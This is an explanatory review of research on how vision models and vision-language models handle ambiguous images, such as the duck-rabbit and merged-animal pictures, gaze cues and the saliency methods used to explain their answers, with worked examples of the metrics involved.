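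Chance is harder to rule out with only 80 silhouettes. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the 95 per cent interval for κ can be 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures, and they recommend at least 1,000. Athreya and Malladi compare each model with ten people at once, which should reduce the noise somewhat. Even so, the many accurate models with a lower κ than people are better evidence than the difference between any two versions.

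The human score also depends on viewing time, which Geirhos and colleagues report was 200 milliseconds per picture in the original experiment. The models had no equivalent limit. With more time, people might well have named more silhouettes, and their errors might have changed too. This may help explain why most models beat people here, although Kato and colleagues found that networks did worse than people on silhouettes. The image networks also had an advantage in Athreya and Malladi's study, because the researchers used 80 other silhouettes to fit the step that turns the networks' activity into a category.

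Athreya and Malladi present the silhouettes as a test of closure, but a solid silhouette has no gaps to complete, so the task tests recognition from shape more directly.

### Colours, counts and objects

The other three tasks test grouping by similarity, but their scores do not all measure the same thing. In one, the models chose the odd one out of three coloured marks, and the score is the share of their choices that matched those of 20 online workers. GPT-5.4 Pro scored highest, at 0.767. In another, the models chose the odd one out of three photographed objects. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.562, while the figure for how consistently people's majority choice repeats was 0.863.

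The remaining task was to count the differently coloured groups of points in 40 scatterplots. Athreya and Malladi list the results under "human-likeness", but they had no human answers for these plots, so the score is the share of plots counted correctly. BEiT, an image network that named only 36 per cent of the silhouettes, had the highest score, 0.925. People can usually distinguish only about 6 to 12 colour categories, but no family of models showed a matching drop in accuracy beyond that range.

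A model that resembled people on one task often did not on another. The rank correlations of the models' scores between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A human-like result with silhouettes is therefore weak evidence that a model groups colours as people do, and presumably even weaker evidence of how it interprets a duck-rabbit image.

### Pictures without a clear label

These tests all require an answer, but a person might reasonably decline to name a badly blurred animal. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to include such cases. The test has 900 pictures and ten possible labels: human and nine kinds of animal, such as tiger, zebra and bear. A model must divide its probability among these labels and an eleventh option, "abstain".

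A model should label 300 of the pictures, including animals in unusual settings, such as generated backgrounds that don't suit them. It should abstain on 400 others, including objects outside the ten labels and chimeras that combine two animals. The remaining 200 are uncertain because the researchers cropped or corrupted them. Several people labelled each of these 200.

A model can give people's most common answer to an ambiguous picture without matching how their answers are distributed. Suppose six of ten people say "bear" and four cannot tell. A model that gives "bear" a probability of 1 matches the majority, but one that gives "bear" 0.6 and "abstain" 0.4 is closer to the whole group. Hu and colleagues' duck-rabbit curves also compare proportions, but people in that experiment had to choose an animal rather than abstain.

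The pictures on which a model should abstain are less useful for comparing concepts, because the right answer depends partly on the rules of the test. For example, models must abstain on drawings and sculptures, but most people would call a drawing of a tiger a tiger. The chimeras are the most like the duck-rabbit, but naming either animal counts as wrong.

### Different answers from similar representations

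Two observers may also give different answers even though they represent pictures similarly. The response format is one possible cause. In Athreya and Malladi's study, CLIP chose the human odd one out for 50 per cent of the object triplets, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose image network is also a version of CLIP, did so for 32 per cent. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than it could have by always choosing the same position, and several nearly always did.

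Athreya and Malladi conclude that the written answers reflect little of the grouping in the image networks. But the researchers also tested CLIP and LLaVA in different formats. CLIP received the three objects separately, and they calculated which was least similar to the others. LLaVA received one picture with three numbered objects and had to reply with a number. It could therefore score lower because it failed to match numbers to objects, even if it represented the objects as CLIP did. Takatsuki and colleagues found evidence for both animals inside LLaVA, which is another reason not to judge a model's representations by its answers alone.

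Random slips can also make similar observers look different. Two people might judge every picture in a two-option task identically and be right about 80 per cent of them. If each then presses the wrong key on a random 10 per cent of trials, their accuracy falls to 74 per cent and they agree on 82 per cent of the pictures. At that accuracy they would agree on 61.5 per cent by chance, so κ is only 0.53.

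Klein and colleagues prove that κ is zero whenever one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, so a κ of zero does not always imply different strategies, contrary to Geirhos and colleagues' argument. For example, κ would be zero for one person who identifies every duck correctly and another who occasionally presses the wrong key. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend pictures that observers get right about 75 per cent of the time.

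Among the ten people who named the silhouettes, κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 between pairs. The two people with a κ of 0.15 presumably both know what a bear and a bicycle are. A model with a κ of 0.15 may lack something that people have, but we can't tell from κ alone. We could measure how often people disagree with themselves by showing them the same pictures twice, and similarly check a model's consistency by asking it the same question in several formats.

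## Gaze direction and eye position as added training information

A small red circle near the duck's bill made several vision-language models more likely to answer "duck". Newen and colleagues tried something similar in training. They marked an animal's eye or drew an arrow in the direction of its gaze, then tested whether classifiers did better on ambiguous pictures. The marks helped, apparently by a lot. It is much less clear whether the arrow's direction contributed, because an arrow that starts at the eye also marks the position of the head.

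### Two animals in one body

Newen and colleagues' collection, Ambivision, has over 200 images, each showing one animal hidden in the body of another, such as a penguin inside a horse. The researchers generated the images with ChatGPT, using about 150 prompts for each one they kept, or roughly 30,000 in all. Only 41 are in colour, because convincing colour illusions were harder to produce.

One prompt asked for a fusion of a tiger and a falcon that would look like a crouching tiger from one angle and a swooping falcon from another. The researchers also used Gestalt principles such as proximity when writing the prompts.

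Each image comes with the names of both animals and a box around each one. The labels also give the position of each animal's eye (the right eye, if both are visible) and the direction the animal is looking.

The main collection includes only images in which the two animals differ in eye position, gaze direction or both. In one image, a lion and an eagle look in the same direction, but their right eyes are in different places. Images in which the animals differed in neither feature were kept in a separate folder and not used in the experiments. This selection suits a test of whether networks can use eye and gaze information, but the results cannot show how often that information would help with ambiguous images in general.

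The researchers varied the eye position and gaze direction within each kind of animal so that these labels would not give away the animal. If every rabbit in the collection faced right, for example, a network could learn to answer "rabbit" from the direction alone. They also asked ChatGPT for different poses and art styles. ChatGPT kept drawing owls looking straight at the viewer, but asking for a flying owl or other specific poses produced more variety.

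A plot of all eye positions shows them spread widely over the images, though more often near the middle than the edges. There is no similar plot of gaze directions, and no count of how many owls still look straight ahead. A simple check would be to train a classifier on the eye and gaze labels without the images. If it identified the animals better than chance, the labels would still contain information about which animal is shown.

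### The arrow

Newen and colleagues define the tip of the gaze arrow as

g = e + αd

Here e is the position of the eye, d is a unit vector giving the direction, and α sets the arrow's length. Suppose the eye is at (150, 60), the direction is (−0.8, 0.6) and the arrow is 40 pixels long. The tip is at (150 − 32, 60 + 24), or (118, 84). Image coordinates usually start at the top left corner, so this arrow points left and down.

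Two animals in an ambiguous image can share an eye but have different gaze arrows. In a duck-rabbit with its eye at (150, 60), the duck's gaze direction is (−1, 0) and the rabbit's is (1, 0). Arrows of length 40 would therefore end at (110, 60) for the duck and (190, 60) for the rabbit. A circle around the eye would look the same for both animals.

The researchers call d the gaze direction but define it as the direction of the head. The two can differ, as when a person glances sideways without turning their head. They differ more in ducks and rabbits, whose eyes are on the sides of their heads. The arrow therefore shows which way an animal faces.

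An animal that looks straight at the viewer has a gaze direction of (0, 0), so the formula puts the tip of its arrow on the eye and the arrow shrinks to a point. If most of the owls had kept staring forwards, a missing arrow would have been a good sign that the animal was an owl.

### Training on marked images

The researchers prepared four versions of the images: plain, with a gaze arrow, with a circle around the eye, and with marks in random places. They then trained five classifiers on them, three ResNets and two VGG networks, all pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They tried three learning rates (0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000005), which set how much each training step changes a network's weights, and trained for up to 1,000 passes through the images. Only the marks differed within each comparison. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named either animal.

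Both the arrow and the circled eye raised accuracy by "over 20%", presumably percentage points, and both did better than plain images and random marks. Circling the eye worked best, and the circle only had to be close to the eye.

Supplying the same information as numbers did not detectably improve accuracy. The researchers appended the eye position and gaze direction to the network's features just before the final layer, and trained a small extra network on the combination. By that stage, a ResNet has averaged its features over the whole picture, so the extra network cannot match the eye position to the features there. A mark drawn on the image, by contrast, affects the features at that spot from the first layer onwards. The result also suggests that the numbers alone are little help in predicting which animal is present, which is some reassurance about bias.

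A gain of 20 points may represent very few pictures. The paper does not report how many images the researchers set aside for testing. If it was a fifth of the collection, or about 40, the marks would have added eight correct answers. All five networks improved, which makes a chance result less likely, but they all learned from the same small collection. The researchers call the improvements significant without reporting a statistical test.

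The main score also does not test whether the arrow resolves the ambiguity, because either animal counts as correct. If the arrow belongs to the penguin and the network answers "horse", the answer still counts. A network that always named the outer animal could score 100 per cent while ignoring the arrow. Newen and colleagues say that they got the same results when only one animal counted, but they do not say whether it was the animal with the arrow. A better test would show each image twice, once with each animal's arrow, and give credit only if the network's answer changed to match. Li and colleagues used the same logic when they tested models on pairs of camouflage pictures, one with the animal and one without.

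The researchers added arrows to the training images, but the paper does not say whether the test images also had them. If they did, the network was getting a hint from someone who already knew what the animals were, and the gain might disappear on unmarked pictures. If they did not, the network had learned something from the arrows that it could apply without them, which would be a far more impressive result. Marked test images seem more likely, because one of the paper's example explanations is for an image with an arrow.

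### Does the direction matter?

The circle around the eye did better than the arrow even though a circle has no direction, which is the best reason to doubt that direction caused the improvement. The parts that best distinguish many animals, such as ears, bills and muzzles, are near the eye, so any mark there directs the network to the most informative part of the picture. This would also explain why a roughly placed mark was good enough. When the two heads are in different places, the mark also shows which one to use.

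The random marks show that adding just any mark is not enough. But most of them presumably miss the head, so they differ from the arrow in position as well as direction, and the comparison can't show which difference matters. Other marks could separate the two.

| Mark | Shows where the head is | Shows which way it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from the eye (tested) | Yes | Yes |
| Circle around the eye (tested) | Yes | No |
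| Mark in a random place (tested) | Rarely | No |
| Arrow from the eye in a random direction | Yes | No |
| Correct arrow, moved to a corner of the image | No | Yes |
| Circle around a foot | No | No |

The arrow from the eye in a random direction would be the most useful addition, because it has the same shape and starting point as the original. If accuracy stayed just as high, the original arrow's direction would have contributed nothing. The arrow in the corner would test whether direction helps without the eye's position, and the circled foot would test whether a mark anywhere on the animal's body helps.

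The existing labels allow another check without any new marks. When two animals share an eye, an arrow can show which animal is meant, but a circle can't. When they face the same way and have separate eyes, only the position of the mark can tell them apart. If direction matters, arrows should work better than circles on the shared-eye images. Each group might be small, since there are only about 200 images.

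Even if gaze direction helps, someone has to supply it. An annotator can draw the duck's arrow on the duck-rabbit only after deciding to treat the drawing as a duck, so the arrow already contains part of the answer. A network looking at an unmarked duck-rabbit would have trouble working out the direction before the animal, because the same lines suggest both.

Newen and colleagues also claim that such a small addition removes the ambiguity for people, but they report no experiment with people. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Newen completed a doctorate, says in its announcement of the paper that AI struggles with ambiguous images in ways "surprisingly similar to humans". It adds that eye position or gaze direction can significantly improve accuracy and interpretability. The training experiment gives some support to the accuracy claim. No human data support the comparison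 with people, and the interpretability claim depends on a handful of example explanations.

An experiment with people would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could briefly show each image with the first animal's arrow, the second animal's arrow, an arrow in a random direction, or no arrow, and ask people which animal they see. The answers for the images without arrows would also show whether people find those images ambiguous.

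### Learning from where viewers look

Earlier research used a different kind of gaze, where viewers look in a picture. An eye tracker can record this while people label images, so it takes little extra time. *Gaze Latent Support Vector Machine for Image Classification* (Wang, Thome and Cord, 2017) reports that collecting gaze data takes about one second per image, compared with 26 seconds to draw a box around an object.

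Their classifier chooses a region of the picture and bases its answer on that region. During training, it receives a penalty if people hardly looked there:

gaze penalty = 1 − (density of fixations in the chosen region / highest density in any region)

If the chosen region has a density of 4 and the most viewed region has a density of 10, the penalty is 0.6. For pictures without the object, the penalty is reversed and pushes the classifier towards regions that people ignored. The researchers also released a collection of 2,000 food pictures in 20 categories, with viewers' gaze recorded for each.

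Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, applied a similar idea to a small neural network. For each photograph, they mapped where people looked and which regions most influenced the network's score for the correct label. They then trained the network to reduce both its classification error and the mean squared difference between the two maps.

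Suppose people spend 70 per cent of their viewing time on the quarter of a photograph that contains a cow and 10 per cent on each of the other quarters. If the network relies on all four quarters equally, the mean squared difference is (0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) / 4, or about 0.07. If the network's reliance matches the shares of viewing time, the difference is zero.

With 2,000 training photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.85 with gaze data and 0.81 without it. Without gaze data, it needed 4,000 photographs to reach 0.86, so gaze data nearly halved the number of labelled photographs needed. Gaze data raised the AUC by only 0.01 with 1,000 photographs and not at all with the full training set.

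Gaze also seemed to help most with the kinds of object on which the ordinary network did worst (a correlation of −0.85 across ten categories). Part of this pattern would arise anyway, because a category that already scores close to 1 has little room to improve, and one that scored badly by chance will probably do better the next time. *Observational Supervision for Medical Image* (Saab) later reported a gain of 2.4 AUC points over several other methods on medical images.

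Both the food classifier and Saab and colleagues' network use gaze only in training, so they must have learned something they can apply to new pictures without it. Newen and colleagues have not clearly shown this for Ambivision. But the circled eye could still work much like viewers' gaze, because it mainly indicates where the useful evidence is. An arrow from the eye indicates this too, but also conveys the animal's own gaze direction.

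Research on viewers' gaze has the same problem of separating a specific benefit from a general one. Saab and colleagues only compared training with gaze to training without it. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so rewarding a network for relying on the centre of every photograph might also have improved it. *GazeAct* (2026) compared real gaze with substitutes of this kind in robots learning to handle objects. The real gaze came from people operating the robots remotely, and the substitutes were based on the centre of the image or its most noticeable parts. The substitutes improved performance on some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task.

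*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) included the most informative controls. The researchers recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects or searching busy scenes. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on worked solutions that another model had written using the recorded fixations. Each step in these solutions referred to a point in the image. After training, they tested Qwen3-VL-8B on new questions.

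| Fixations used to write the solutions | Accuracy | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| All of them | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| All of them, but from a different trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| A flexible selection, with other points allowed | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The last column measures how much better the model's chosen points predict where people look than a uniform guess does. Predicting one half of the human data from the other half gave a score of 1.97.

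When the solutions had to include every fixation, using fixations from the right trial rather than a different one made the model choose points more like people's but barely changed its accuracy. Using gaze as a flexible guide raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points over using none. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the versions trained with and without gaze both scored 68.8 per cent, though the one trained with gaze still matched people's eye movements more closely.

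The researchers needed the version with the wrong fixations to separate the effect of the gaze from the effect of the solution format. Ambivision needs a similar comparison for direction, in which each arrow starts at the correct eye position but points in a direction taken from another image.

### How well models read gaze

A model can use depicted gaze in an unmarked picture only if it can work out the gaze direction itself. Recent tests of vision-language models, mostly using pictures of people, suggest that they are weak at this.

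Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VL4Gaze*, asked models which of eight directions a person was looking in. GPT-5 was right 44 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 12.5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, reached 85 per cent after training on gaze questions.

The kind of training made a large difference. On the full test set, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33 per cent before training and 86 per cent after training on all four kinds of question in the collection. When it trained only on questions about what a person was looking at, it scored 45 per cent on questions about gaze direction. Models can evidently get better at naming what someone is looking at and still be poor at saying which direction they are looking in.

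Newer models do better. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the gaze direction a model reported and the correct one. On 1,000 photographs, the average error was 16.4 degrees for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4 degrees for ChatGPT 5.4, compared with 11.0 degrees for a specialised gaze model. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

The prompt also affects accuracy. With a basic prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error was 48.5 degrees. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the error to 36.2 degrees, and adding two worked examples and more detailed guidance reduced it to 30.7.

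The models' scores were closer to the specialised model's when they only had to judge whether two people were looking at each other. ChatGPT 5.4 scored 0.88 and the specialised model 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that this task depends more on understanding the social situation than on precise geometry. Two people in conversation are probably looking at each other, so a model could answer correctly without working out the exact direction of their gaze.

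In ordinary photographs, context can also help show where someone is looking, because people often look at whatever they are holding or using. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these cues. The researchers took 1,360 photographs of a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked models to choose the object. The table below covers photographs in which the person could turn their head naturally.

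| Viewer | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from a similar set of pilot photographs, which the researchers considered about equally difficult. In an earlier round, 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than chance.

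In other photographs, the person kept their head still and moved only their eyes, so the head pointed at one object and the eyes at another. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the person was looking at. Sharper images did not improve GPT-5.2's accuracy. The models also did worse than people when the head and eyes pointed at the same object, so following head direction instead of gaze cannot be their only problem.

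The researchers told the models to answer without showing their reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's errors in the other study, so these scores may understate what the models can do. But Gaze-LLE, which does not depend on a prompt, also had trouble with these photographs. On the web photographs that Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues used, its average error was 11.6 degrees, close to a human viewer's 11.0 degrees. Its good results there may depend partly on heads and surroundings that reveal the answer.

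Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training pictures in which the head and eyes point different ways. When they trained Gaze-LLE further on some of their own photographs, its accuracy on those where the head and eyes point different ways rose from 16 to 34 per cent. This supports their explanation, though the model was still far less accurate on these than on the natural photographs (77 per cent). The training and test photographs also showed the same few people.

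Following the head would be less of a drawback with Ambivision, because its arrows show the direction of the head. But a model must first decide which head to follow or, in a figure like the duck-rabbit, which end of the head is the front.

There is less evidence about animals. *Orient Anything* (2024) includes questions such as "Which side is the animal facing in the picture?", with the options left, right, towards the viewer and away from the viewer. One of its examples describes a horse with its head turned left and its body facing away. Because even an ordinary animal's head and body can face different ways, a useful test has to specify the head.

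*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025) tested 26 vision-language models on the orientation of objects more generally and found that models that did well on other spatial tests scored close to random on this one. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, illustrates the questions, which range from whether a car faces towards or away from the camera to its exact angle. Models that do poorly with a car are unlikely to do better at judging which way a hidden penguin faces.

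None of these tests uses ambiguous animals, but Ambivision's labels would make such a test possible. Researchers could ask a model in separate conversations which animal it sees and which way the animal's head faces, then check whether the answers are consistent. In the duck-rabbit, the duck faces left and the rabbit faces right, so "duck" and "right" would be inconsistent. Researchers could also show the mirror image to detect a model that had simply memorised that the duck faces left.

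## Whether explanations can tell two readings of one image apart

Newen and colleagues argue that information about an animal's eye and gaze would improve both a classifier's accuracy and the explanations of its answers. In their main example, the duck-rabbit, the same lines form both animals, so saliency maps for "duck" and "rabbit" could look identical, and neither would explain why the classifier chose one over the other. They conclude that explanations should identify concepts, such as gaze direction, instead of highlighting pixels.

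This argument combines two problems that need different solutions. The first is that a map for "duck" alone does not compare the duck with the rabbit, which researchers can fix by making maps that do. The second is that a map cannot show a relation between parts, such as which way a head faces, and drawing the map better would not change that.

The maps for the duck and the rabbit can differ even though both readings share the same lines, because a network may weight parts of the drawn head differently for each. How similar the maps are depends on the network and on how the method assigns credit to each pixel.

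### Three ways to make a saliency map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, uses the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a small grid that shows how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM gives feature map A_k a weight that depends on how much the score y for the chosen label would rise if the map's values rose slightly:

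α_k = average of ∂y / ∂A_k over all positions in the grid

saliency map = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero

Suppose a bill pattern has a weight of 0.5 for "duck" and a fur pattern has a weight of −0.2. Where the bill map has a value of 4 and the fur map has a value of 2, the result is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Where there is only fur, the result is negative and the saliency map shows nothing. In the VGG network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard picture. An eye and the start of a bill can easily fall in the same cell.

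Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in one photograph. When they asked another model the colour of a fire hydrant, Grad-CAM's map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant and its map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. In both pictures the evidence for the two answers was in clearly different places, but it may not be in a duck-rabbit.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which gives every pixel its own value. The method starts from a baseline picture x′, often plain black, and gradually turns it into the real picture x. For pixel i,

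value_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F / ∂x_i along the way

F is the network's output for the label. The gradient is averaged because a gradient measured only at the end can miss an important pixel. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 50 and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 100 the gradient is zero, but the average gradient from 0 to 100 is 0.01, so the pixel's value is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Across all pixels, the values always add up to the difference in F between the real picture and the baseline.

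The choice of baseline can determine what the map shows. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets no credit. For a duck-rabbit drawn in black ink, only the paper would then get credit, not the lines.

LIME treats the network as a closed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They grey out random selections of these patches, record the network's output f each time, and fit a simple model g that adds up a weight for every visible patch. The fit minimises

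Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a partly greyed-out picture, and π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original. A limit on the number of patches, ten in one of the paper's examples, keeps the explanation short. LIME explains each label separately, so it also does not compare duck with rabbit.

Images of merged animals may be especially hard for LIME to explain. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's superpixels follow sharp boundaries and work poorly when one object partly covers another. If a superpixel contains parts of both a penguin and a horse, LIME can give it only one weight per label.

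### Prototypes and discovered concepts

PIP-Net, from Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, is a classifier designed to explain itself. It learns a set of prototypes, which are typical parts that it displays as example patches from the training pictures. At each location, it divides a probability of 1 among the prototypes. The highest value that prototype d reaches anywhere in the picture becomes its presence score p_d, and the score for label k is

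score_k = Σ p_d w_dk, where no weight w_dk is negative

If a bill prototype has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for "duck", it adds 1.8 to the duck's score. Unlike an ordinary classifier's probabilities, the final scores do not have to sum to one, so the duck and the rabbit can both score high or both score low.

PIP-Net's training pushes each patch towards a single prototype. In the duck-rabbit, the patch that forms both the bill and the ears would either match one prototype more strongly or split its probability between the two. PIP-Net also keeps only each prototype's highest value anywhere in the picture, which discards its location. The score would not change if the bill moved to the other side of the eye, unless the network had learned separate prototypes for the two arrangements.

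ACE searches for concepts in a trained network. It cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups segments that produce similar activity in the network, discards outliers and estimates how much each group matters to the class. For birds, one group might contain beaks and another wings. Nobody has to name the concepts beforehand, but ACE can only find concepts that appear as pieces of a picture, such as a beak, and not relations between pieces, such as the beak being to the left of the eye.

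### What the methods showed on merged animals

Newen and colleagues applied four of these methods to their collection of merged animals and showed examples of failures. Grad-CAM had trouble separating the areas where the two animals mix. Integrated gradients produced very similar maps for "rabbit" and "bear" on one picture. Both maps marked the bear's face, and the map for "bear" also marked the rabbit's head.

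PIP-Net's explanation for "eagle" marked both the eagle's feathers and the fur of the cheetah merged with it. One of its eagle prototypes included a tiger's eyes. For birds, ACE picked out some dots on a wing, an area that might have been wings, and an apparently meaningless area at the bottom of a picture. It found neither eyes nor gaze direction.

These failures could come from the network instead of the explanation. If a network uses the rabbit's head as evidence for "bear", an accurate map should highlight it. Newen and colleagues say that the model has trouble distinguishing the two animals. Sundararajan and colleagues judged their method by mathematical requirements because they could not find an experiment that separated errors in the network from errors in the explanation.

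ACE's result has the same problem, because failing to find gaze direction would count against ACE only if the network had been using gaze direction. If accuracy improves when researchers draw an arrow on a picture, that is not evidence that a network trained without arrows had already learned gaze direction.

The explanations looked better after training with arrows. On a picture of a badger and a pigeon, LIME's explanation for "badger" highlighted the arrow and included less of the area around the pigeon's eyes and of the region where the animals overlap. On a picture of a fox and a bear, Grad-CAM's map for each animal covered less of the other. On a bird, PIP-Net marked a wing pattern and, together with its arrow, a spot that could be either the beak or the eye.

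Newen and colleagues selected these examples and gave no score for how often explanations improved. The PIP-Net example doesn't show the same picture explained before and after the change, so it cannot show an improvement. LIME's highlighting is good evidence that the arrow affected that answer, but LIME only compares the picture with and without the patch, so it would highlight the arrow whether the network used the arrow's direction or only its position near the eye.

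### Comparing the two readings directly

Similar maps can still contain enough information to tell two readings apart. Suppose a network scores the duck-rabbit by adding evidence from two patches. The left patch shows the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears, and the right patch shows the back of the duck's head or the rabbit's mouth.

| | Left patch | Right patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
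| Rabbit score | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Duck minus rabbit | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The left patch supplies 67 per cent of the evidence for the duck and 60 per cent of the evidence for the rabbit, so the two maps would look much alike. The difference between them shows that the left patch favours the duck and the right patch favours the rabbit. Researchers can check this by covering each patch in turn. With both patches visible, the totals are equal, so softmax gives each animal 50 per cent. Covering the left patch should leave the rabbit 0.2 ahead, with a probability of 55 per cent, and covering the right patch should do the same for the duck.

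A map based on this difference is called contrastive. It shows why the model answered "duck" rather than "rabbit", instead of only why it answered "duck". The duck-rabbit therefore shows a weakness of explaining each answer separately, but it does not yet show a limit of pixel-based explanations.

The subtraction has to happen before the maps are processed for display. Programs often scale each map so that its highest value is 1, which gives (1, 0.5) for the duck and (1, 0.67) for the rabbit. Subtracting those gives (0, −0.17), so the left patch wrongly appears to favour neither animal. Grad-CAM's ReLU causes a similar problem because it removes negative evidence from each map. Integrated gradients has no such step and is linear, so subtracting the unscaled map for "bear" from the one for "rabbit" gives exactly the map for the difference between the two outputs. Newen and colleagues could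 have tried this on their rabbit-bear.

Contrastive maps are several years older than the merged animals. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" A later version, from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, subtracts the weights of a similar class d from those of the class c that the map explains:

α_k(c, d) = α_k(c) − γ α_k(d), where γ sets the strength of the comparison

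One example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird that resembles the grandala. Ordinary Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for the two species because both have blue bodies. After the subtraction, the map highlighted the wings, where the two species differ in colour.

The default setting of γ = 0.6 would not work on the two-patch duck-rabbit. It gives 2 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 0.92 for the left patch and 1 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.28 for the right, so both still appear to support the duck. Only γ = 1 gives 0.2 and −0.2. Partial subtraction suits photographs with one correct label and a similar wrong one, but an image with two equally good readings needs full subtraction.

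To measure whether a map finds distinguishing details, Zhang, Gu and colleagues covered the most highlighted pixels and calculated

relative drop = (fall in probability of c) − (fall in probability of d)

Covering 5 per cent of the pixels in a large set of bird photographs gave a relative drop of 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with the contrastive version. The contrastive version also gave a larger drop on a second set of birds and on cars, but the difference was small each time.

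Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how common near-identical maps are. For each photograph, they made maps for the network's two most probable labels and compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in each. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM passed on only one of four networks, DenseNet, and failed on that one when they took the maps from a different layer. Similar maps are therefore a common problem on ordinary photographs, and the duck-rabbit is an extreme case.

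Their own method, CASE, removes the part of a label's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of its most common rival labels. With the two-patch weights as gradients, CASE would turn (2, 1) into about (0.15, −0.23), which again assigns the left patch to the duck and the right patch to the rabbit.

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but low overlap is easy to achieve, since two maps that each highlighted a random 5 per cent of the pixels would share only about 5 per cent of their highlighted pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also covered the highlighted pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on most networks, but on VGG the average fall was 0.132 for CASE and 0.154 for the best alternative. Evidence that two labels share can strongly affect a network's confidence without helping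 to distinguish the labels.

Swapping features can also show which parts of an image separate two labels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaced features in a picture of a cactus wren that a network had mislabelled as a roadrunner. Features of the head had led the network to answer "roadrunner", while the area around the feet was decisive for "cactus wren". A similar experiment on a duck-rabbit could replace the features at one end of the head and check whether the answer changes.

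Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that each map should come with the question it answers, such as "Why a husky?" or "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" One way they score maps for the second, contrastive kind of question is to gradually cover the highlighted regions and track the gap between the two labels' probabilities. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet, a method that combines gradients from several layers scored 25.1, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.6, and integrated gradients scored 13.5. This tests whether the highlighted regions affect the network's choice, but not whether people understand the maps.

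### Why a map cannot show "faces left"

Two networks could both detect bills and eyes perfectly but use different rules for labelling a picture "duck". One outputs "duck" whenever both parts are present, and the other only if the bill is to the left of the eye. On a picture of a duck facing left, covering either part stops both networks from outputting "duck", so LIME would give them the same map, with the bill and the eye highlighted. Mirroring the picture reveals the difference, because only the first network still outputs "duck".

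A contrastive map can show that the bill and the eye favour the duck over the rabbit, but it scores each region separately and gives no score to the relation between them. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised a similar limit in LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the answer, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

The duck and rabbit readings differ in which end of the head is the front. Facing left doesn't by itself identify the duck, because the mirror image is just as ambiguous and its duck faces right. Many classifiers train on randomly mirrored photographs, which teaches them to give the same label in either direction, so keeping track of left and right may be of little use to them.

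Concept-based methods can test such a relation if people define it first. Kim and colleagues introduced one in 2018, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as heads with the front on the left, and comparison pictures that do not. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in the network's internal activity that best separates the two sets. For each picture, TCAV calculates

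sensitivity = (gradient of the label's score with respect to the internal activity) · v

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so moving the activity slightly towards "front on the left" would raise the label's score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures that have a positive sensitivity.

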